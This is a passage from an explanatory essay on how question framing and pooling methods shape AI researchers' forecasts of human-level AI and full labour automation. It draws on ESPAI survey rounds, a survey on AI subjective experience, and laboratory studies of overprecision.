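Both averages give her two curves equal weight, which is fair to the two questions but not necessarily accurate. A simple model shows how little we can learn about the right weights from her answers.

Let m be the 50% date that an unbiased question would draw from her. Let d_P be the date from her fixed-probabilities curve (20 years) and d_Y the date from her fixed-years curve (39 years). Each is off by a bias b, which belongs to that direction of asking, and by a one-off slip e:

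$$\ln d_P = \ln m + b_P + e_P$$

$$\ln d_Y = \ln m + b_Y + e_Y$$

The logarithms make the biases multiply. A bias of 0.69, for instance, doubles every date. Subtracting one equation from the other removes m:

$$\ln d_Y - \ln d_P = (b_Y - b_P) + (e_Y - e_P)$$

For the expert the left side is about 0.67, which means that one date is nearly twice the other. If the slips are small, this pins down the difference between the biases. It leaves their level open, because raising ln m by any amount and lowering both biases by the same amount fits the answers equally well. All of these readings are possible:

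| Unbiased date (years) | Her fixed-probabilities date, as a multiple of it | Her fixed-years date, as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 28 | 0.71 | 1.39 |
| 39 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 78 | 0.26 | 0.5 |

In the top and bottom rows, her answers from the two directions are either both too early or both too late, so no average of them with positive weights can equal the unbiased date.

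Surveying more people doesn't solve the problem. Random errors average out across thousands of respondents, so a large survey can measure the gap between the two directions precisely, but the gap can't distinguish the rows of the table because it is the same in all of them. Even perfect agreement between the directions wouldn't show that the answers are right, because both questions could lead people to halve the time until the event.

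If the analyst gives weight w to ln d_P and 1 − w to ln d_Y, the bias of the result is

$$w\,b_P + (1-w)\,b_Y$$

This is zero when w equals b_Y / (b_Y − b_P). Equal weights therefore work only in the 28-year row.

Equal weights are still defensible. If we know nothing that distinguishes the two directions, we should treat their biases as equally likely to be early or late and equally likely to be large. The best estimate of ln m is then the midpoint, which gives 28 years. But the same reasoning implies considerable uncertainty about that figure, which a merged curve with a single 50% date doesn't show. If the gap is the only clue to how large such biases are, the one-standard-deviation range around 28 years runs roughly from 20 to 39 years, which were her two original answers.

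Equal weights are a convention, and the analyst needs information from outside the answers to improve on them. Lindley and colleagues describe a meteorologist who forecasts rain with a probability of two thirds and sees it on only half of those days. Anyone with that record can read his "two thirds" as "one half". The equivalent here would be a set of forecasts in both directions about events whose outcomes are now known. Experiments on questions with known answers can also help. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas et al., 2008) reports a slight but consistent advantage for fixing the value and asking for the probability. If that result carries over to AI timelines, it would be a reason to give the fixed-years curve more weight.

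### From one expert to a survey

Surveys face the same choice on a larger scale, and three procedures are in use.

For the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues computed one group curve for each direction and averaged the two. For the 2022 and 2023 rounds, they averaged all the individual gamma curves together, regardless of direction. The two procedures give the same result when the two groups of respondents are the same size. If 1,000 people gave dates and 500 gave probabilities, averaging the group curves would still count each direction equally, while averaging individuals would count the dates twice as much. In 2023 the two HLMI groups were nearly equal in size, and people who gave dates had 51% of the weight.

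The 2023 halves reached 50% after 17 and 34 years, and the combined curve reached it after 24, slightly before the midpoint of 25.5. Averaging probabilities makes the merged curve cross 50% where one curve is as far above 50% as the other is below it. The steeper curve covers that distance in fewer years, so the merged curve crosses 50% closer to where the steeper curve does. The invented expert's averaged probabilities likewise reach 50% two or three years before her averaged years do.

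For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of all the respondents' gamma shapes and, separately, the median of all the scales. The group forecast is the gamma distribution with those two values. Their plan, written before the analysis, was to average probabilities, but they changed it because earlier research had found the median parameters more accurate. They add that the method is simpler to compute, is less sensitive to outliers, and pulls the group's probabilities less towards the middle.

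On their data, the group curve was steeper than the average of probabilities but had a similar 50% date, 2060. They also reanalysed the 2016 answers and got a 50% date of 2058, compared with the 2061 that Grace and colleagues had found.

Taking the median of each parameter separately can give odd results, though, because the forecast dates depend on shape and scale together. Suppose three experts have shapes of 1, 4 and 10 and scales of 30, 6 and 10 years. Their 50% dates are about 21, 22 and 97 years away. The median shape is 4 and the median scale is 10, and a gamma with those values reaches 50% after 37 years. That distribution combines one expert's shape with another's scale, and two of the three experts expected the event much sooner. In a large survey such mismatches may partly cancel, as the close agreement on 2060 suggests, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

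### Mean or median

Adamczewski compared ways of pooling the 2023 answers across respondents. Averaging the years failed because a few extremely distant years dominate the mean. A method that works for merging one expert's two curves can fail completely for pooling the answers of a thousand experts.

Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which responds more strongly to extreme forecasts. Forecasts of 1% and 10% have an ordinary mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of odds of about 3.2%. Changing the 1% to 0.1% lowers the ordinary mean only to 5.05%, but lowers the geometric mean of odds to 1.0%. For the survey, he could compute the geometric mean of odds only after capping the extremes. When he limited all probabilities to between roughly 10% and 90%, the result was close to the ordinary mean. Using the ordinary mean is therefore roughly like assuming that nobody was more than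 90% sure of anything. He finds this rather severe, since the fixed-probabilities form itself includes questions about 10% and 90%.

That left the mean of probabilities and the median. The median is convenient because the median probability at each year and the median year at each probability trace the same curve. For example, at least half the experts give a probability of 50% or more by 2050 if and only if at least half of them have a 50% date of 2050 or earlier. Adamczewski believed this was a theorem and asked readers for a proof or a counterexample. Taylor and Meng attribute the result to a 2013 paper by Hora and colleagues and extend it to slanted lines.

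With an even number of curves, the median is usually the average of the middle two, so the direction of averaging matters again. Among 1,700 respondents this makes no practical difference, because the middle two are almost identical. With one expert and two curves, the median is just the average of both, and the analyst must again choose between 84 and 81 years.

For every milestone that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean, crosses it and ends above it, so it describes a more confident group. His preferred summary combines the median with curves that pass through each respondent's answers, and it also pools the HLMI and FAOL questions, with equal weight for each. His table sets it beside the earlier method:

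| Pooling | Milestone | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean of probabilities | FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median | HLMI and FAOL together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published 50% date for FAOL is 2116, slightly later than the one in his table.)

The combined curve takes 55 years to climb from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for the mean HLMI curve and nearly 800 for the mean FAOL curve. It is narrower than either, even though pooling two questions with very different answers should have added disagreement, because it uses the median. The median at each date is the middle expert's probability, regardless of how far away the others are.

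The median across experts can hide a large minority. Suppose 51 experts are sure that an event will happen before 2050 and 50 are sure that it will happen after 2100. The median curve reaches 100% before 2050 and does not reflect the other 50 experts at all. The mean is about 50% from 2050 to 2100, which is a fair picture of the group. The FAOL answers come close to this case. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near one. When opinion splits like that, the median depends on the few people in the middle and on the exact balance between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities halves of the sample.

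Adamczewski rates the numerical effect of using the median instead of the mean as high, but his confidence that the median is better as "very low". He is more confident about showing the spread of opinion next to the curve. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for automation by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. Those ranges are more informative than the difference between 2047 and 2073.

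### One headline or two curves

Pooling two directions, or two milestones, produces a curve that no group of respondents gave. Some people see this as the purpose of pooling and others as its main fault.

Adamczewski argues that a survey will end up with one headline number whether or not its organisers provide one. He looked at 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the HLMI date, the earlier of the two, and one gave both. He concludes that presenting the results separately mostly lets people pick the figure they like. He also calls the earlier analyses inconsistent because they kept HLMI and FAOL separate but merged fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers without also showing them separately. In his view, science always aggregates things that are alike in some ways and different in others.

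In a footnote, he considers the opposing view that expert opinion may be unstable or undefined. If changing the question from "how likely by 2043?" to "by what year?" halves the expected wait, perhaps most respondents had no settled date in mind. An average of the two answers would then reflect the questionnaire's wording as much as the experts' beliefs. Grace and colleagues come close to this view in their paper on the 2023 survey, where they treat the framing effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy and suggest that even aggregate answers may be a poor guide.

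Merging also makes a forecast look more certain than it is. The published HLMI curve has a narrow 95% confidence band, which reflects the sampling error in the average of 1,700 people's answers and doesn't widen with the gap between the two halves of the sample. That gap is 17 years, much larger than the sampling error, but readers can't see it in the combined curve.

Merging answers to fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions is easier to defend than merging answers about HLMI and FAOL. Fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions are by definition about the same curve, so at most one set of conflicting answers can be right, and a compromise is still an estimate of that curve. Adamczewski regards HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and expects the same date for both in principle, but their definitions differ. A respondent could consistently expect machines to manage every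 occupation some years before they manage every task, and averaging the two dates would not give that person's forecast for either event.

A forum post titled *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* quotes Adamczewski's summary of the pooled forecast and offers a bet to people who expect advanced AI much sooner than the median expert does. The pooled date of 2073 is later than the familiar 2047 mainly because it includes the FAOL answers, which were already public. The researchers who answered had not changed their minds.

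Adamczewski himself wants the separate results to remain available, so the disagreement is mostly about which result to headline. A single curve is defensible as the headline result if the same graph also shows the two directional curves. These add only two lines, and anyone who later learns which direction is more accurate can use them to change the weights.

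## Surveys that randomly assign the direction of the question

Each ESPAI round randomly splits many experts between the two versions of the question, so it is also an experiment on wording. It can show how much the direction of the question changes experts' answers in general, which one expert's conflicting answers cannot show.

### Who answered, and how the split worked

For the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 authors of papers at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences. In 2023 they wrote to authors from six venues, at 18,459 working addresses.

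| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

(The HLMI and FAOL counts for 2016 include answers that later cleaning might have removed.)

With response rates this low, the forecasts may not represent all AI researchers. The comparison between directions is safer, because nobody could choose whether to take part based on which version they would get. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some participants the HLMI question and others the FAOL question.

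All three rounds fixed the same probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and the same numbers of years ahead (10, 20 and 50, with 40 replacing 50 for HLMI). An appendix to the 2016 paper lists the years as 10, 25 and 50, but *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) gives that round's medians for 20 years, not 25.

The comparisons of the two directions here use the 2016 and 2023 rounds.

### Twice as long for HLMI

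The 2023 HLMI curve reaches 50% after 34 years for people who gave probabilities and after 17 years for those who gave dates. The combined curve reaches 50% after 24 years.

Those figures depend on gamma curves, so a useful check is to compare them with the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates. The table shows the median and, in brackets, the range that holds the middle 70% of answers.

| Question in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
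|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0 to 50%) | 0% (0 to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4 to 75%) | 2% (0 to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% (10 to 95%) | 10% (0 to 60%) |

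The raw HLMI answers differ by the same factor as the curves, so the choice of curve can't have produced the gap. Among respondents asked for a date, the median for a 50% chance is 20 years away, while among those asked for a probability, the median reaches 50% only at 40 years. For a 10% chance, the figures are 5 and 10 years.

The ranges in brackets are much wider than the gap between versions. Among people who gave dates, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI run from 7 to 50 years, a factor of seven. Knowing which version someone answered would therefore hardly help predict their forecast. But the version still makes a large difference to the headline date, because a big sample largely averages out individual differences but not the effect of the question.

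The 2016 survey provides weaker evidence of the same effect. Grace and colleagues ran a regression on each respondent's 50% date, controlling for region, gender, seniority and citations. People who gave dates expected HLMI about 29% sooner than people who gave probabilities (a difference of 0.34 in log waiting time, p = 0.044). The standard error is large, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a factor of two. In the same regression, researchers who had studied in North America expected HLMI to take nearly three times as long as those who had studied in Asia.

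According to Grace, people in the 2016 survey gave later forecasts under fixed years for most of the tasks and occupations, as they did for HLMI. The online crowd workers with whom the team had tested the questions did the same. Grace and colleagues report the same pattern in 2022 and 2023.

### Near and distant milestones

The effect is as clear for retail salespeople as for HLMI, even though retail sales is a familiar job that most respondents expected to be automated within a few decades. This suggests that the effect doesn't arise only because HLMI is a strange idea, where a small change in wording might sway people because few have a settled view about when machines will do everything.

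Adamczewski reports that among people who gave dates for retail sales, the 85th percentile of the answers for a 50% chance was 20 years, so at least 85% of them thought the job had at least a 50% chance of being automatable by 2043. Among people who gave probabilities, the median for 2043 was 50%, and a quarter answered 30% or less, so at most 75% thought the chance was at least 50%. The gap between the two groups is therefore at least ten percentage points. Roughly 390 people answered each version, so the sampling error of the difference is about three points.

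The answers for 2073 are further apart. The median probability for that year was 90%, but more than 85% of the people who gave dates put their 90% point well before 2073.

To see whether the gap grows with distance, we can look for probabilities that both groups' medians happen to reach. The 10% level allows three comparisons:

| Milestone | 10% point from dates | 10% point from probabilities | Ratio |
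|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 15 years | 20 years | 1.3 |
| HLMI, 2023 | 5 years | 10 years | 2 |
| FAOL, 2023 | 40 years | 50 years | 1.25 |

FAOL has the largest gap in years but the smallest as a ratio. The gap can also be measured in odds at a fixed date. In 2016, the two medians for FAOL within 50 years were 10% and 3%, which differ by a factor of 3.6 in odds. The medians for HLMI within 40 years were 50% and 30%, a factor of 2.3, so FAOL, the more distant milestone, again has the larger gap.

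These comparisons also suffer from rounding. People who estimate waiting times tend to write 5, 10, 20 or 50, so a median can double because a few respondents moved up one round number. Asking about fixed years gave later dates for HLMI, FAOL and retail sales, so the data support a consistent direction of effect. However, they don't support a rule such as "double the date", which would overcorrect the 10% point for FAOL by decades.

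### The larger gap between HLMI and FAOL

Changing the milestone has an even bigger effect than changing the direction. In 2023 the combined forecasts reached 50% after 24 years for HLMI and after 93 for FAOL, a gap of about 70 years and nearly a factor of four. The direction of the question moved the HLMI date by 17 years and a factor of two. The milestone gap is also stable in sign. Grace and colleagues report these years for a 50% chance:

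| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap between forecasts for HLMI and FAOL appears whether people are asked for dates or probabilities. In 2023, people who gave dates put the 50% point 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL. People who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. In 2016, the median probabilities for 20 years were 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, which Grace points out is a factor of a thousand.

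Because the two effects add up, someone who quotes selectively can accurately report very different medians from the same survey in the same month. The HLMI answers given as dates support "AI researchers see even odds within 20 years", while the FAOL answers given as probabilities support "AI researchers see a 10% chance within 50 years".

Unlike the gap between the directions, the gap between the milestones may partly reflect their different definitions. Before the FAOL question, respondents also had to name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have drawn their attention to obstacles that people asked about "every task" never considered. The survey can't separate the effect of this earlier question from the effect of the definitions.

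### When a change in the mix looks like a change of mind

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. That shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two question directions within the 2023 round. Comparing answers to one direction in one round with answers to the other direction in the next could therefore produce a shift of this size without anyone changing their mind.

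Suppose that opinion stays unchanged from 2023, but one survey asks three quarters of its respondents for probabilities and the next asks three quarters for dates. Interpolating between the known results of 34, 24 and 17 years gives a combined forecast of about 29 years for the first survey and 20 for the second. A newspaper could then wrongly report that experts had shortened their timelines by almost a decade.

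The danger is greater for narrow tasks, whose forecasts moved by only one year on average between 2022 and 2023. If a task is expected in ten years, and people who give probabilities put it twice as far off as people who give dates, then raising the share who give dates by about 15 percentage points would bring the combined forecast forward by a year.

The equal split in each round is the main protection, since chance imbalances are small in samples of this size. Grace and colleagues also tested the change on the fixed-probabilities answers alone, so the mix of question types could not affect the result. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after setting aside the most extreme answers at both ends. The average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, with an interval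 from 13 to 62. About one year of each reduction is the time that passed between the surveys.

The published test covers only the people who gave dates, but another comparison in the paper also counts against the mix of question versions as an explanation. In 2023, the forecast from respondents who gave probabilities reached 50% after 34 years, sooner than the 37 years of the *combined* 2022 forecast. The forecast would therefore have moved somewhat earlier even if every 2023 respondent had been asked the version that tends to give later dates.

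The 2023 round also drew respondents from four additional venues, which seems to have mattered little for HLMI. Grace and colleagues compared authors from the original two conferences with the rest and found that the two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by about three months. For FAOL the difference was about six years, still small compared with the 48-year drop in the combined forecast.

Comparisons between ESPAI and other surveys also need to match the question format. Most earlier polls had asked for dates, so Grace compared their medians, which ranged from 2035 to 2050, with the median of 2057 from the 2016 respondents who also gave dates. Using the combined 2016 forecast of 2061 would have widened the gap between the 2016 researchers and their predecessors by four years only because of the question format.

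### Does the effect extend to other questions?

All the ESPAI rounds share a questionnaire and a research group, so the survey on subjective experience by Dreksler and colleagues is a useful check. In May 2024 they questioned 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. They defined an AI system as having subjective experience if it perceives things or has feelings, such as pleasure and pain, from its own point of view. The fixed years were calendar dates, including the present.

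| Question | AI researchers, median | US public, median |
|---|---|---|
| Year of a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that one exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |

For the end of the century, dates again imply a higher chance than probabilities do, as in ESPAI. Researchers who gave dates put a 90% chance at 2100, while those who gave probabilities put the chance by that year at 70%. The public's answers conflict more, with dates implying a 90% chance by 2075 and probabilities a 60% chance by 2100.

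The pattern reverses near the present. A straight line between the researchers' 10% in 2030 and 50% in 2050 gives 18% for 2034, but the researchers who gave probabilities said 25%, and the public said 30%. For HLMI in 2023, the same calculation gives 23% for ten years ahead, but the people who gave probabilities said 10%. So at ten years ahead, asking about fixed years produced an earlier forecast in the first survey and a later one in the second.

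The two curves must then cross in between. The fixed-years version has no question between 2034 and 2100, so the crossing point is hard to locate. A straight line across that gap puts the researchers' 50% point at about 2071, two decades later than the 2050 from the version that asked for dates. A curve that rises quickly at first and then slows, which is more typical of such forecasts, puts it at about 2055. For the public, the two estimates are 2078 and 2063.

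Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the directions in the 50% dates from their fitted distributions (p = 0.882). With about 1,100 fitted respondents, the test should easily have detected a doubling like the one for HLMI. But it compares only the middle of each distribution. One direction could still make people spread their probability more widely, giving the event a higher chance of happening within the next decade and a lower chance of happening by the end of the century, without changing the 50% date.

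Part of the gap at the far end probably comes from people who doubted the event would ever happen. The fixed-probabilities version had no "never" option, and the research team warn that this may have made its forecasts too early. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI systems would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that can't name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, whereas people asked for probabilities could write 60% for 2100.

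The survey also asked respondents to guess how their own group and the other group would answer the middle question, and the AI researchers' guesses went against the ESPAI pattern. Researchers given fixed years guessed that their colleagues would put the chance by 2034 at 50%. Those given fixed probabilities guessed that their colleagues would name 2049 or 2050 as the year of a 50% chance, about 15 years later. The fixed-years guess was far off, since the colleagues' actual median for 2034 was 25%, while the guess of 2049 or 2050 was almost exactly right. When researchers guessed the public's answers, fixed years again gave the earlier date, 2034 against 2040.

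Guessing other people's forecasts differs from forecasting, and people who have no idea may be drawn to answering 50%. Even so, these results suggest that asking about fixed years doesn't always produce later forecasts than asking about fixed probabilities. It did in all the ESPAI comparisons, which concern the automation of human work, but for subjective experience it did so only for the distant dates.

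### What the random split can establish

Because ESPAI split its respondents at random, the large gap between the two halves must come from the questionnaire, unless dropout differed between them.

Dropping out does not look like a serious problem. In 2023, the most-skipped question asked for the number of years until AI researchers' own occupation would be automatable, and 90.3% of those who saw it answered. Even if 10% of the people in the fixed-probabilities half had skipped the HLMI question, and all of them expected HLMI later than almost anyone else, including them would move the median time to a 50% chance from 20 years to about 23, and it would have to reach 40 to close the gap.

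A more worrying possibility is that some people misread the fixed-years version. It asks for a running total, so the chance within 50 years includes the chance within 20. A respondent might instead divide 100% among the three periods. If they wrote 10%, 30% and 60%, they would mean that the event was certain within 50 years, but their answers would be read as a 60% chance. Grace and colleagues removed sets of answers that fell over time, since a running total can't fall. They also removed sets that added up to 100% from anyone who had given a falling set. This would not remove 10%, 30% and 60% from someone who had given no falling sets.

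This could account for some of the gap, but the retail example suggests it is not the main cause. The medians there were 50% for 2043 and 90% for 2073, which add up to 140%. That total would be strange if many respondents had been dividing up 100%, yet the gap between the directions was still large.

The difference between the two forms' answers may also depend on the particular years and probabilities in the questions. Asking about 5, 10 and 15 years might produce different probabilities from asking about 10, 20 and 50, and asking for the 1% and 5% dates might produce different years. Nobody varied those numbers within a round, so the 17-year gap was measured only for these six questions. Laboratory studies of dates and durations suggest some possible reasons why the answers differ, but ESPAI was not designed to distinguish between them.

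Nor can the split show which half is closer to the truth, however large the sample, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know.

The split also doesn't show how any particular respondent would have answered the other version. If the typical date is twice as far away in one version, it could be that everyone's time estimate would double, or that half of the people would not change their answer and the other half would quadruple their time estimate. Some people might even move the opposite way.

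The answers can still be used to estimate the minimum share of people who would contradict themselves. Anyone who gives 2043 or earlier as the year of a 50% chance must, to be consistent, also give at least a 50% chance by 2043. For retail sales, at least 85% of the half asked for a year gave such a date, and at most 75% of the half asked for a probability gave such a probability. Because the halves are alike, at least about one in ten researchers would have given conflicting answers if asked both versions, assuming they responded to each as similar people did. The true share could be far higher, because people who err in opposite directions cancel out in this calculation.

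## Laboratory experiments on how the question format changes the width of a forecast

Nobody can check the ESPAI answers about HLMI yet, so the surveys can't show whether either version of the question makes people overconfident. Psychologists test for overconfidence by asking about quantities whose values are already known, such as the population of Burma, or soon will be, such as next month's temperature in Pittsburgh. Most of these experiments measure how wide a forecast is. Experiments on dates and durations address the separate question of whether forecasts are too early or too late.

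Experimenters judge the width of people's intervals by counting how many contain the true value. If someone gives ten 90% intervals, about nine should contain it. If only five do, the intervals are too narrow for what she knows, which psychologists call overprecision.

Laboratory experiments use close counterparts of both question formats. In interval production, the experimenter sets a probability and the participant supplies the values, as in "Give the smallest interval that you are 90% certain contains the population of Burma." A fixed-probabilities timeline question is a kind of interval production, since the years for 10% and 90% are the ends of an 80% interval. In interval evaluation, the experimenter sets the values and the participant supplies the probability. A fixed-years question is closer to this, although it has one boundary instead of two.

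### Producing intervals and evaluating them

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) wrote about format dependence, meaning that the same knowledge looks well or badly calibrated depending on how people have to express it. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) summarise this earlier work in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*. People are often fairly realistic when they state the probability that a claim is true, such as that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants, but they do much worse when they have to produce intervals. Even intervals they call 100% certain often contain only about 40% of the true values.

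In those earlier comparisons, the probability questions had one boundary and the intervals had two. Hansson and colleagues therefore compared the formats on identical intervals. Twenty students each produced 120 intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Twenty other students each received the intervals from one student in the first group and rated, in steps of ten percentage points, how likely each interval was to contain the true population.

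The students who rated intervals were overconfident by about 10 percentage points on average, and those who produced intervals were significantly more overconfident (p = 0.004). When the raters then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the producers. Their earlier advantage evidently came from being given the intervals, not from any special insight into their own ignorance.

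Winman, Hansson and Juslin reported two more experiments in *Subjective probability intervals* (2004). The overconfidence in the intervals people produced was "almost abolished" when people evaluated the same intervals. The researchers also turned this finding into a procedure, which Haran, Moore and Morewedge describe in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010). A participant sees an interval and estimates the probability that it contains the answer. If her estimate is above the target probability, the next interval is narrower, and if it is below, the next is wider, until her estimate matches the target. The resulting intervals were less overprecise than directly produced ones, but people went back to narrow intervals as soon as they had to produce them unaided.

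A timeline survey could use this procedure to find an expert's 50% date without requiring her to name a date herself. If she gives a 70% chance of HLMI by 2050, the next question would be about 2045, and the year would keep changing until she answers 50%.

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* compares the two directions most directly. Participants made choices instead of typing numbers. In the fixed-probability method, they compared a bet on the unknown quantity with a bet on a probability wheel, a disc whose coloured sector shows the chance of winning. The wheel stayed the same, and their choices led to a value of the quantity. In the fixed-value method, the value stayed the same and their choices led to a probability. Fixing the value gave slightly more accurate and precise points on the CDF, and the probabilities more reliably rose with the value, as they must in a CDF. It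 was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. The advantage may have been small because step-by-step comparisons with a wheel help people even when they are giving values.

### Small samples from memory

Hansson and colleagues explain format dependence with the naïve sampling model, which doesn't assume any bias in how people think. Someone who doesn't know Burma's population recalls perhaps four other Asian countries whose populations she does know. The model is called naïve because she treats these four as representative of all Asian countries.

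If she has to evaluate an interval of 25 to 60 million, she counts how many of her four countries fall inside it. If one does, she answers 25%. If she has to produce a 50% interval, she picks limits that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of her sample.

The same memories produce different errors in the two cases. The share of a small sample that falls inside a given interval is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors nearly cancel across many questions. The spread of a small sample is too small on average, because four countries seldom include the extremes. Hansson and colleagues calculate that with four examples, this narrowness alone reduces the hit rate of a 50% interval to 39%, and that the rate falls further to 34% because the sample is also off-centre.

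The arithmetic is simplest for someone who takes her smallest and largest examples as the limits. With n examples there are n + 1 places where the unknown value could fall: below all of them, above all of them, or in one of the n − 1 gaps between neighbours. If the unknown value comes from the same population, each place is equally likely, so

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

Intervals based on three examples contain 50% of the true values, those based on four contain 60%, and those based on seven contain 75%. In a simulation with real country populations, Hansson and colleagues likewise found that "100%" intervals based on three examples contained about half of the true values.

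An expert might imagine four ways that AI could develop, with HLMI arriving after 8, 15, 30 and 60 years. If asked for her 10% and 90% dates, she would write 8 and 60. By the formula, this 80% interval has only a 60% chance of containing the true date, even if her scenarios are a fair sample of the possibilities. If asked instead how likely HLMI is within 20 years, she would count two of the four scenarios and write 50%. A colleague with four other scenarios might write 25% or 75%, but the average over many such experts would be about right.

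Small samples should therefore make fixed-probabilities curves too steep and leave fixed-years answers noisy but roughly unbiased. Fixed-years answers should then imply higher probabilities than fixed-probabilities answers in the early years and lower ones in the late years. The survey on subjective experience by Dreksler and colleagues shows this pattern, although sceptics among the respondents may account for part of the difference in the late years.

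The HLMI answers don't fit the small-sample explanation. In 2023, the medians for both a 10% and a 50% chance were twice as far away for people who gave probabilities as for people who gave dates. This looks like a shift of the whole curve, though medians across groups could hide differences in the width of individual curves.

The model also has a consequence for averaging across experts. Let σ² be the variance of the population from which people recall examples. One person's n examples have an expected variance of only (n − 1)σ²/n. However, the averages of different people's samples also vary, with a variance of σ²/n. A mixture of everyone's curves has both kinds of variance:

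$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2$$

Averaging probabilities therefore restores the full width even if every individual curve is too narrow, but averaging years doesn't, because it cancels the disagreement between people. This may partly explain why averaged quantiles failed Cooke's calibration test so much more often than averaged probabilities did. But the equation assumes that people draw their examples independently. AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so they probably share many of their examples, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares.

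### A probability for every category

An experimenter can divide the whole range of possible answers into categories and ask people to assign a probability to each, with a total of 100%. Haran and colleagues compared this method with asking for an ordinary 90% interval. From each person's category probabilities they computed the narrowest 90% interval they could, so that intervals from both methods should contain the right answer 90% of the time.

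| Quantity | Participants | Hits, direct 90% intervals | Hits, 90% intervals from categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month later | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The higher hit rates came from wider intervals, since the midpoints were no closer to the truth. For the presidents, the intervals from categories were 36 years wide instead of 18.

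The Pittsburgh participants also answered in a third format, which resembles a fixed-probabilities timeline question. They gave one temperature that they were 95% sure the actual temperature would exceed, and another that they were 95% sure it would not exceed. The resulting intervals contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, no more often than direct intervals, even though they were on average slightly wider than the intervals from categories. Eight very wide intervals raised that average but added few hits. Haran and colleagues note that Soll and Klayman had earlier found that asking for the two ends separately reduced overprecision only modestly.

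The temperature results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Everyone in Pittsburgh forecast temperatures that turned out to be between 67°F and 73°F, and everyone in Washington forecast temperatures that turned out to be between 31°F and 40°F, so one mild or cold spell could have changed most of the hits in either experiment. The questions about presidents are a better test because the sixteen correct years are spread over a century.

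People who assign probabilities to categories may also let the categories shape their answers. Fox and Clemen argued in 2005 that people start by dividing the probability evenly among the options and then adjust too little towards what they believe. The Washington experiment allows a partial check, because it varied both the range of temperatures on the form and the number of categories. On average, people with ten categories gave a probability above zero to 4.2 of them, and people with twenty categories gave one to 6.4. Halving the size of each category would have nearly doubled the number used if the intervals had stayed equally wide. The number rose by only about half, so the finer scale made the intervals narrower.

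When the range doubled from 100°F to 200°F but the categories stayed at 10°F, the average interval stayed at about 33°F. If participants had spread their probability evenly over all the categories, the intervals would have been roughly 90°F and 180°F. They seem instead to have spread it over a handful of categories near their best guess, so the size of the categories mattered more than their number.

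ESPAI's three fixed years divide the future into four periods: the first ten years, the next ten, the stretch up to year 50 (or 40 for HLMI), and everything later. Splitting probability evenly among these periods gives cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. If an expert believes 2%, 5% and 15% but gives the even split a weight of one fifth, she would answer about 7%, 14% and 27%, which more than triples her probability for the earliest date. If the survey used 5, 10 and 15 years instead, the even split would still pull her answers towards the same three percentages, and her forecast would be much earlier.

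The median answers in 2023 for full automation of labor were far lower than an even split would give, so most respondents can't have been strongly attracted to one. Fixed-probabilities questions list no time periods, so respondents have nothing to divide evenly.

### Wider intervals without more doubt

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the wide intervals from categories were partly an artefact. People who see ten boxes on the screen may feel they should put something in most of them, even those they consider impossible, which would widen the computed interval without making them less sure.

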